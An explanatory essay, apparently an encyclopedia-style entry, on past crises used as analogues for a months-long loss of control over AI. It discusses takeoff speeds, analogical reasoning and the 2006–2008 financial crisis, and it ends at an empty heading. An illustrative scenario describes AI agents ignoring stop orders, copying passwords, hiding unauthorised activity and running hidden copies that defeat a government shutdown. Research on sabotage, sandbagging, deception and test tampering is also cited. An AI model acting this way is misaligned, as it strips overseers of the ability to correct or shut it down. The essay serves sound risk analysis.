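# Historical crises that unfolded over months or years as analogues for AI loss of control

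## What loss of control over months would look like, and why people compare it with past crises

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. No large case has happened yet, so people who want to prepare for one turn to mathematical models, scenarios or history. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of AI development with a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used a historical comparison in 2020, when she compared the response to the COVID-19 pandemic with a gradual rise of AI.

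The usual historical comparisons are COVID-19 in early 2020, the financial crisis of 2006 to 2008, the July crisis of 1914 that led to the First World War, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, and the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. Each took weeks, months or years, and the people involved received information, argued over it and made decisions while the outcome was still open. The same would be true in some scenarios of AI loss of control.

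### Misaligned AI and loss of control

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding good results rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and this training can produce a system that scores well on what they measured while aiming at something else. For example, a company might train a system to write software that passes a set of tests and end up with one that tampers with the tests.

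A company with a misaligned system still has control if it notices the tampering and can retrain the system or switch it off. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats misalignment as one of two possible triggers. The other is an ordinary malfunction in a system that people have given a great deal of access.

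Official definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers events that have already happened, such as one Stix and colleagues cite, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a joint assessment by a large group of experts, is stricter, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that wording because it restricts the term to catastrophic cases.

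Stix and colleagues tried to sort out the disagreement by looking at what researchers actually describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed the 12 on a chart by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided the chart into three degrees:

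- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here, as does an AI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is damage of about $1.4 billion, which the authors took from a threshold in a US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
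- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

The paper reserves the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, and acknowledges that their boundaries are rough. Its chart also uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so it cannot show a disaster that is enormous but brief, or one that is modest but impossible to stop. The split between bounded and strict is still useful because it separates recoverable disasters from those that leave nobody to recover.

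Gruetzemacher also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines the people in charge of it, from accidental loss of control, in which the fault lies in the wider arrangement of people and AI systems. For example, people might come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot agree to switch it off, or many systems might interact too quickly for anyone to supervise. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists a similar distinction from earlier literature between active and passive loss of control, where passive loss means that people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

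### How fast it could happen

Takeoff is the usual word for AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it as the time from the first AI of human-level ability to AI far beyond that level. On his scale a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

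Bostrom also gave a simple formula for the pace, in which the growth rate of a system's intelligence equals the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by how strongly it resists improvement (recalcitrance). He expected effort to rise around human level, first because success attracts money and later because the AI does much of the improving itself. If resistance stays flat or falls, growth speeds up. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lays out the argument step by step, though its author does not accept the argument. The most doubtful step is the assumption that, around human level, either progress is already explosive or the AI is close to driving most of its own improvement.

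In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using economic output to define takeoff speed instead. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas doubling at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked estimates of past world output for anything faster than slow takeoff, and found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one earlier, around the beginning of agriculture. Christiano thought slow takeoff more likely than not, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

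The two measures can give different results for the same events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that capabilities might advance sharply inside laboratories before companies deploy them. A LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, makes a related point about steady progress, which a simple calculation supports. Suppose AI begins as one-thousandth of the economy and doubles every six months while the rest of the economy stays the same size. After four years, total output is up by only about a quarter. About half a year later, a twelve-month period begins in which total output doubles, with no four-year doubling before it. Christiano's test would class this as fast, although AI grew at a constant rate throughout. A government that waited for the growth figures to confirm the danger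 would have very little time left.

Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one, in which AI advances more than past trends would have predicted, and from a concentrated one, in which a single actor gets far ahead. AI could advance quickly and still follow the trend, with several developers at similar levels.

The historical comparisons concern crises in which some months to a few years pass between the first clear signs and the outcome. This matches the length of Bostrom's moderate takeoff. Such a crisis could also occur within a slow takeoff as Christiano describes it, in which AI gradually gains overwhelming influence and has large economic effects before the most powerful systems exist. For example, an eighteen-month AI crisis could occur while the economy takes four years to double.

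Some forecasts of AI takeoff fall in this range. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites medians of 9 to 18 months from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress. The 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters also consider a much slower takeoff plausible. The length depends partly on developers' choices. In the paper's own model, a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed lasts 69 months if AI companies coordinate, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent, compared with 75 percent if they race. Those percentages depend on how the model is calibrated, but coordination still reduced the risk when the full-speed takeoff was 36 months.

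Sarma and colleagues describe two camps that would reject the middle range. One expects AI that automates AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps out of public view. The other expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress, so that getting from fully automated research to AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything takes a decade or more. If the change happens within weeks, there may be no time for public debate.

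The starting point may be close. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

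### What the middle range leaves time for

In a takeoff lasting minutes to days, people could rely only on safeguards they had already installed. Over decades, they could pass laws, see how well they worked and improve them. Over months or a few years, engineers could investigate an incident and publish their findings, other experts could dispute those findings, and a government could take emergency measures, though it might not have time to pass an ordinary law and set up a new agency to enforce it.

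Extra time would help with some of the responses Gruetzemacher proposes. For accidental loss of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, which need no deliberation once they are in place. Against an adversarial system, he recommends escalating from closer monitoring to network shutdowns and then to cutting off electricity. Somebody has to verify the threat and authorise each of those steps, which is hard to do in a few hours.

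Extra time helps the defenders but can also work against them, because AI keeps spreading through the economy while they deliberate. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely overall to end well than a fast one, but is not unambiguously safer.

### An illustrative sequence

This scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. A company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, maintain software for banks, hospitals and government departments.

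In the first four months, AI agents behave oddly. One at a bank keeps a process running after its operators tell it to stop, and another at a hospital group copies passwords it doesn't need. Engineers fix each problem, and each has an ordinary explanation. Researchers have already seen behaviour of this general kind in tests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists sabotage of human control, deliberate underperformance on evaluations and strategic deception. AI developers also disclosed incidents involving real outside systems in 2026.

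Some researchers then argue that the incidents show the agents share an aim nobody gave them. The company's engineers, who have read the same logs, blame vague instructions and careless permissions. The logs are consistent with both explanations, and there is no agreed test to decide between them because, according to *A Behavioural Framework*, existing studies have not established which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control and which would show only isolated failures.

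Meanwhile the customers rely more on the agents, which are cheap, mostly very good, and also used by competitors. By the end of the first year, the hospital group has laid off the staff who could run its systems by hand, and the company is using some agents to check the work of others. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push in this direction until AI systems have enough access and authority that a single misaligned system or malfunction could cause loss of control. They call this a state of vulnerability.

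In the sixteenth month, investigators find that agents at several customers have been hiding the same unauthorised activity. The government orders a shutdown. The hospitals ask for an exemption because they cannot treat patients without the software. The banks comply, but copies of the agents are running on rented computers that appear on nobody's list, and these copies restore what the banks delete. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may leave dormant copies behind, and that officials hesitate to order a shutdown that would itself do great harm. The episode is a bounded loss of control if people get the agents offline after months of disruption, and it could become a strict one if they never do.

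Nobody in this story could name the day they lost control. They discover the loss in the sixteenth month, but it probably happened as the staff left and the copies spread. This is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem".

### The five historical cases

Much of that sequence depends on whether people believe a warning, how long they argue, and what they have already made themselves dependent on. Anyone building a model or scenario has to assume answers to these questions, but records of past crises show what people did. Each of the five crises bears on a different question.

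| Case | Start | End | Length | Question people use it to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Mid-2006: US house prices peak | September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | A little over two years | What do people do with warnings that show a danger but not its size or timing? |
| Appeasement of Germany | January 1933: Hitler becomes chancellor | September 1939: Britain and France declare war | Six years and seven months | Why do informed people read the same evidence differently? |
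| COVID-19 | January 2020: scientists identify the new virus | March 2020: many governments order lockdowns | Under three months | How long do governments take to act on a usable warning? |
| Manhattan Project | August 1939: Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt | August 1945: the United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Six years | How fast can a state mobilise once it decides to? |
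| July crisis | 28 June 1914: an assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand | 4 August 1914: Britain declares war on Germany | Just over five weeks | How do earlier commitments close off later options? |

The five crises match an intermediate tempo only loosely. The financial crisis fits well and the first months of COVID-19 fit at the short end, but the July crisis was quicker and the other two lasted six years or more. All five ended with governments still able to act and societies able to rebuild, so they are closer to a bounded loss of control than to a strict one.

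## When a past crisis counts as evidence about a future one

Someone who expects governments to respond late to AI because they responded late to COVID-19 is making an argument by analogy. The past case (the source) shares some features with the future case (the target), and the person infers that the target will also have a further feature of the source. Such arguments range from nearly conclusive to worthless.

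### What holds an analogy together

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set analogies out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The COVID-19 argument would look like this:

| | Source: COVID-19 in early 2020 | Target: AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | The virus spreads while officials deliberate | AI systems spread while officials deliberate |
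| Difference | A virus does not plan | A misaligned AI might |
| Unknown feature | Full hospitals make the harm visible | The harm may or may not be visible |
| Inferred feature | Many governments act late | Many governments will act late |

Counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences fails as a way to judge whether a past crisis is evidence about a future one, because a real likeness can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Swans often gather with others of the same colour, and "same colour as" has the same logical properties as "same length as", but nobody would infer that lines of equal length gather in groups.

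A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

Hesse's own test requires that the two cases share observable features, that those features be causally connected to the inferred one in the source, and that nobody has shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties or causes. The encyclopedia entry considers this test too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. His argument was good, but he could also test it, and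 he ended his note by calling for the experiment. Nobody can run an experiment on a future crisis, so an analogy with a past one needs the causal link more than Franklin's did.

The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's test with two conditions. The source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In a historical case the connection will normally be causal, so the COVID-19 argument depends on why governments acted late. If infections simply spread faster than their procedures could handle, AI that spreads faster than officials can deliberate might produce the same delay. If officials were slow mainly because they distrusted early reports from abroad, the speed at which AI spreads gives little reason to expect the same delay,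 and the analogy depends instead on whether officials would trust early reports about AI.

### Four uses of a historical case

People use past crises for four purposes, each of which needs different evidence: to show that something can happen, to estimate how often it happens, to identify a mechanism that may recur, and to persuade.

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Ferguson (2020), in *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*, notes that in 1914 few people, even among the well informed, realized before late July that a general war was imminent. This refutes the claim that informed people always see a catastrophe coming. For a past case to show that something could happen in a future crisis, the records must be reliable and nothing about the future crisis can rule the event out, but the two cases don't have to be very similar.

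A claim about a mechanism has to meet both of Bartha's conditions. It needs evidence of what caused what in the source, ideally including cases where the cause was absent, and evidence that the same parts exist in the target. Ferguson gives an example of an analogy that fails. In March 2020 the Archbishop of Canterbury compared the pandemic to a nuclear explosion, with a colossal initial impact and years of fallout. But people can avoid a virus with the right precautions. Ferguson points out that the same virus reached Taiwan and Italy, and that Taiwan had recorded six deaths by 1 May. The archbishop was right that the effects could last for years, but anyone who used the comparison to predict the death toll would have missed how much it depended on the response.

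Showing that a mechanism is sound does not establish how often it will operate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on forecasting, warns that stories convey risks well but predict them poorly, because most are too specific to be probable and their chains of causes are too short and simple.

An analogy can persuade people without any evidence about the crisis it is applied to. It works if they know the source case and have strong feelings about it, as when leaders in 2020 described the pandemic as a war. This can be a reasonable way to get attention, but any prediction that comes with the analogy still needs separate evidence.

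### Why five chosen cases give no base rate

A base rate is the share of cases in some class that turn out a certain way. Suppose 100 slowly building threats arose over the past century and 20 of them ended in disaster. If a writer picks five famous disasters from those 20, the disaster rate in the sample is 100 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. The writer could have picked five disasters just as easily if 80 of the 100 threats had ended that way, so the sample cannot help anyone decide whether the true rate is 20 or 80 percent. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

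A random draw would be informative. The chance of drawing five disasters out of five is about 1 in 4,900 if the true rate is 20 percent and about 1 in 3 if it is 80 percent, so five disasters would strongly favour the higher figure. But five cases are still very few, and a true rate of 60 percent would also produce five disasters about 1 time in 14.

The five crises usually compared with AI aren't all the same kind of event. Four of them ended badly, but people remember the fifth, the Manhattan Project, because it achieved what its organisers wanted.

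A proper base rate requires a rule for what belongs in the class and a search for every case that fits. Ferguson reports one such count, which found about ten pandemics in recorded history that killed more than 0.5 percent of the world's population, including four that killed more than 3 percent. Early records are poor, but the count gives a rough idea of how often huge pandemics occur. Estimating the chance that a new outbreak will become one would also require counting the outbreaks that died out.

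*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes, sets of past cases from which a forecaster might take a starting probability for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt and thought the main reason was that superhuman AI has no real precedent. The starting probability also depends heavily on which class the forecaster chooses. Very few new technologies have come close to ending humanity, but disaster for the existing inhabitants is much more common in cases where a more capable species arrived in their habitat. Forecasters cannot use history to settle which class AI belongs to, because that is part of what people disagree about.

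### Munich and Korea in the Vietnam decisions

In 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's administration committed US combat troops to South Vietnam, officials often spoke of earlier crises. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, interviewed senior officials and studied newly declassified documents, and concluded that such analogies helped shape the decisions rather than only justifying decisions already made. He argues that leaders use analogies to process information and weigh options, and that the three most important analogies of the period can explain the choices the United States made.

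The first was Munich, where Britain and France agreed in 1938 to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. The usual lesson was that giving way to an aggressor leads to a larger war, which made the stakes in Vietnam look enormous. The second was Korea, where US-led forces had kept the South out of communist hands in the war of 1950 to 1953. This suggested that intervention could work, but also that China might enter the war, as it had in Korea. The third was Dien Bien Phu, the battle in which Vietnamese forces defeated France in 1954, which suggested that the United States might lose as well.

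In both Korea and Vietnam, a communist north attacked a non-communist south allied with the United States, so Korea looked like a close match for Vietnam. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major communist powers directed the Korean War so heavily that their aims eclipsed those of local communists, while the war in Vietnam had local roots. Many commentators think the American failure to recognise the Vietnam War's nationalist character was central to what went wrong. If the result in Korea depended on outside powers being able to call a halt, Vietnam lacked the feature that mattered most.

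Khong's evidence is stronger than a collection of speeches, because officials speaking in private have less need to impress the public. But it cannot show what Johnson would have done if nobody had mentioned Munich. Vietnam later became an analogy too. In an essay on the dangers of relying on such comparisons, Jeffrey Record treats Munich and Vietnam as perhaps the two most influential analogies in US foreign policy.

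### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help officials use history more carefully. They had noticed that discussions of a new situation tended to jump straight to what should be done. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes their main remedy. Before anyone proposes an action, staff list what is known about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, they list its similarities to the present and its differences. May's rule of thumb was to keep talking until they had found at least three of each.

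The first lists, of what is known, unclear and presumed, would have been useful in the earlier story about AI agents at banks and hospitals. After four months, people knew that one agent had kept a process running against instructions and that another had copied passwords. It was unclear whether these incidents had a common cause. Everybody presumed that the agents would stop if ordered to, and the hospital group later relied on that presumption when it laid off staff. Neustadt and May recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption, which they called Alexander's question. A failed shutdown drill would have changed this one, but nobody had run a drill.

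The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, an introduction to the book for military planners, applies the second pair of lists to President Truman's analogies for the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, he thought of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. In each case a stronger state had moved against a weaker one. But South Korea's army fought, unlike Austria's, and by 1950 the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

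Truman had lived through all three events. Inboden's *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience* (2013) distinguishes four types of history that policymakers draw on: experience, memory, tradition and study. Experience and memory will tend to supply recent and vivid cases, whether or not they are the closest analogues. For the same reason, COVID-19 was an obvious comparison for an AI researcher writing in 2020.

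Neustadt and May's best example of good practice was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they did use. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but comparing a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. He had also recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and was determined not to stumble into a catastrophe in the same way.

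Neustadt and May chose this case because it went well, and others as "horror stories" because they went badly, so their book does not show how much the method improves decisions. Someone could also list three likenesses and three differences that are all irrelevant, so the useful step is to ask afterwards which of them the conclusion depends on.

### The analogies people use for AI

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what effects it has. They include a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity. Nearly all compare AI to a thing rather than an event, so they describe AI itself but not how a crisis would unfold.

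Maas argues that such comparisons affect which technologies people build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame them, and how legislatures and courts respond. For example, the US military described the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which expanded its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. But the influence was limited, as most of the second group still favoured law and order, though by a smaller majority.

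An analogy that supports a prediction can be wrong, as the Korean War may have been for Vietnam. Other analogies direct attention. Calling AI a weapon makes people think about proliferation, and calling it a product makes them think about consumer safety, and both concerns are real. According to the review, an analogy cannot in some sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is fair for analogies that direct attention.

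Researchers have studied the comparison with nuclear weapons most closely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies play a leading part in developing it, it changes quickly and unpredictably, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

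Hatz accepts these differences between AI and nuclear technology but thinks the critics overlook the comparison's purpose. She finds that it supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry over AI, and provides warnings about what will not work. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because after 1945 serious people proposed placing dangerous nuclear activities under international control. She argues that the comparison can be useful in these ways even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology.

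Her defence works best for the ambitious proposals. Here the history shows only that leaders can take such ideas seriously, and one case is enough for that. Warnings need more evidence. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control, and one work in the review concludes that it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Inferring that a similar plan for AI would fail requires believing both that this was the cause and that rivals would see an AI plan the same way. This inference depends on a mechanism, so the differences between the cases matter again. Hatz also cites the authors' caution that the nuclear age is a single case and that nobody can observe how it would have gone otherwise.

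The proposal to control computer chips as governments control uranium and plutonium is a more careful use of the comparison. Controls on nuclear material work because it is physical and a bomb needs it. Advanced AI needs chips, which are also physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, so similar controls could work. Its proponents also note where the comparison might fail. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Nuclear material also has no equivalent to a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which others can use once they are released without repeating the training.

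### Whether a catalogue of precedents shows more than possibility

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) matches each of thirteen ways superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe with historical cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm. The first is power asymmetry, in which a smarter and better organised group enters a domain, rebuilds it to suit itself and leaves the earlier occupants unable to reverse the change. Miller, who wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, wanted to show that these fears follow recurring patterns and are not fantasies.

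The catalogue succeeds as proof that such things can happen. One reader planned to use it as a standard reply to people who ask how an AI could take over. The catalogue also helps identify mechanisms. If superior organisation led to domination in many different places and periods, the pattern probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

But the essay also says that history "often" shows the stronger party dictating the future. A list of successful takeovers, however long, cannot support that claim about frequency, for the same reason that five chosen disasters cannot. We would also need to know how many stronger parties tried and failed, and what the weaker side did to stop them. When a commenter raised the lack of successful defences, Miller agreed that including them would have made the essay stronger. The thirteen sections also don't combine into one strong argument, because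 each supports a different conclusion.

Some decisions require knowing only that an event is possible. A hospital group that learns its software might one day refuse to shut down has good reason to hold a drill, which costs little, whether the chance is 1 percent or 30 percent. A government deciding whether to halt AI development for several years would want to know how likely a loss of control is, and that probability can't be determined from a catalogue of precedents.

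## Partial warning: the financial crisis of 2006 to 2008

A partial warning is evidence that raises the probability of a disaster without showing its size, timing or cause. A damp patch at the foot of a dam is a partial warning if such patches are more common on dams that later fail than on sound ones, and noise if they are equally common on both. Water pouring through a crack is a clear alarm, because it leaves almost no doubt that the dam is failing.

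Noise can include good evidence about some other danger. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter describes how several US agencies each held part of the evidence that the Japanese attack of 1941 was coming. Some of that evidence got lost among signals that Japan would strike southward or into Siberia.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 dams, or 5 percent, fail within ten years. A damp patch appears on 40 percent of the dams that will fail and 10 percent of those that won't. Among 1,000 dams, 20 of the 50 that will fail and 95 of the other 950 have a patch. A dam with a patch therefore has a 20 in 115 chance of failing, or about 17 percent.

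The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of failure start at 1 to 19, and the patch multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 19. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise them to 16 to 19, a probability of 46 percent. A second inspector's report of the same patch would not raise them further, because it is not independent of the first.

The usual rule is to act when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss that acting would avert, exceeds the cost of acting. If a repair costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 10 percent, so 17 percent is high enough and the patch changes the decision. If the repair costs $30 million, 17 percent is too low. If it costs $2 million, it was worth paying for even before anyone saw a patch.

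The owner could also wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, examines this choice for an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must either alert a decision-maker now or try to learn more. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive while action can still work.

### How mortgage losses became a run

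During the US housing boom, lenders gave many mortgages to subprime borrowers, people with poor credit records. Investment banks bought these loans by the thousand, pooled them and sold securities that entitled investors to the borrowers' payments. The securities came in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the top one, usually rated AAA, lost money only after losses had wiped out the tranches below it.

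This protected the top tranche well. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes deals in which the lower tranches made up 20 percent of the pool. If selling a foreclosed house recovered half the loan, 40 percent of borrowers could lose their homes before AAA investors lost any money. Investors eventually lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA mortgage securities issued in 2006. But banks had also pooled the lower tranches of many deals into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and sold the top layers of those as AAA too. When house prices fell across the country, the lower tranches failed together, and these repackaged securities did far worse than the original AAA securities.

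The banks had bought many of their holdings with borrowed money, much of it due the next day. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities as collateral for cash and must repay the cash the next morning unless the lender agrees to renew. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. A 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. These figures come from the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel created in 2009 to explain the crisis.

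An overnight lender had reason to leave a bank as soon as it suspected that other lenders might, even without knowing that the bank was insolvent, because the last to leave might not get its money back. A bank that loses its lenders has to sell securities at once, which pushes prices down and causes losses at every other firm with similar holdings. Outsiders could not tell which firms held the worst securities, so they also withdrew money from firms that might have been sound. The Cato Institute counted at least ten institutions whose runs are described in the Commission's report.

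### From the housing peak to the rescue law

House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by the end of 2011, according to *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). By early 2007 many more subprime borrowers were missing payments, and the lenders that specialised in them were failing. New Century, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy on 2 April.

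Five days earlier, Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), had told Congress in his testimony *The economic outlook* (2007) that the effect of the subprime problems on the wider economy and financial markets seemed "likely to be contained". His reasons were that subprime loans with variable rates made up a little under 10 percent of all mortgages, most other borrowers were still paying, and employment was growing. He also acknowledged that housing might fall further and drag down jobs and consumer spending. But he did not discuss how banks funded their mortgage securities, and the damage spread through that funding. At a later hearing of the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess had proved to be a contagion.

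In June 2007 two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns reported enormous losses on subprime securities. Federal Reserve officials discussed the collapse and mostly considered the funds "relatively unique", although many others were exposed to the same risks. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Banks around the world became reluctant to lend to one another.

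Bear Stearns responded to a warning by trying to make its funding safer. That August it told a credit rating agency that it would rely less on unsecured short-term loans and more on repos, which market participants considered relatively safe, according to the Commission. The Commission also reported that neither Bear Stearns nor its competitors foresaw that repo lenders might refuse to accept risky mortgage securities, and eventually even US Treasury bonds, as collateral.

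Bear Stearns's lenders withdrew in March 2008, days after the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised the big investment banks, had expressed comfort about those banks' capital. The Federal Reserve broke with seventy years of tradition by lending $30 billion to induce JPMorgan Chase to buy Bear Stearns, according to an account published by the public broadcaster VPM (2009).

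Officials were still learning basic facts in the summer of 2008. The Treasury did not understand how bad the finances of the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were until August, a few weeks before the government took them over. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was asking what exposures Lehman Brothers' more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created. Lehman failed on 15 September, and the next day the government rescued the insurer AIG. Bernanke later told the Commission that 12 of the 13 most important US financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

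Congress authorised $700 billion for a rescue on 3 October 2008, four days after the House of Representatives had rejected an earlier version of the bill. This was 18 days after Lehman failed, but almost 14 months after BNP Paribas froze its funds. The Federal Reserve could lend over a weekend, but spending on this scale needed a vote, and Congress did not hold one until the danger was clear.

### Who warned, and of what

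In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in a speech to a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that fund managers gained much more from good results than they lost from bad ones (*The Greenspan Era*, 2005). This encouraged them to take tail risks, which have a small probability of a severe loss and pay well the rest of the time. For example, a manager who guarantees a borrower's debt collects a premium every year and looks skilful until the borrower defaults. Managers also had reason to copy one another, because a manager who failed along with everyone else would not look worse than the competition.

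Rajan also doubted that banks could supply cash in another market panic as they had in 1998. In that panic, frightened investors moved money into banks, which lent it to companies that needed it, but by 2005 banks themselves depended on markets staying open. He concluded that the changes in finance might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Rajan was right about the hidden tail risks and about the banks' dependence on markets. But he mentioned mortgages only in passing, gave no date, and said nobody would know whether his worries were serious until a shock tested the system. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). Kohn started from what he called the Greenspan doctrine, named after the Federal Reserve's chairman and based on great trust in private interest and technological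 change.

Others saw different parts of the problem. The economist Robert Shiller calculated that US house prices had risen by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004, which showed how unusual the boom was but not when it would end. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, came closer to predicting the full sequence in September 2006, when he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund to expect a housing bust, mortgage defaults and a deep recession. He had also warned for years that foreigners would stop financing the US trade deficit and the dollar would plunge, but in the panic of late 2008 investors bought dollars. At the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Claudio Borio and William White argued in 2003 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices could threaten the financial system even while inflation was low.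 That was the right pattern to watch, though it could persist for years before a crisis.

These people are well known today partly because they turned out to be right. Foote and colleagues note that academic economists disagreed at the time about whether house prices were justified. An official in 2005 had to choose among confident experts without knowing which of them would turn out to be right.

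### Ignored or disbelieved

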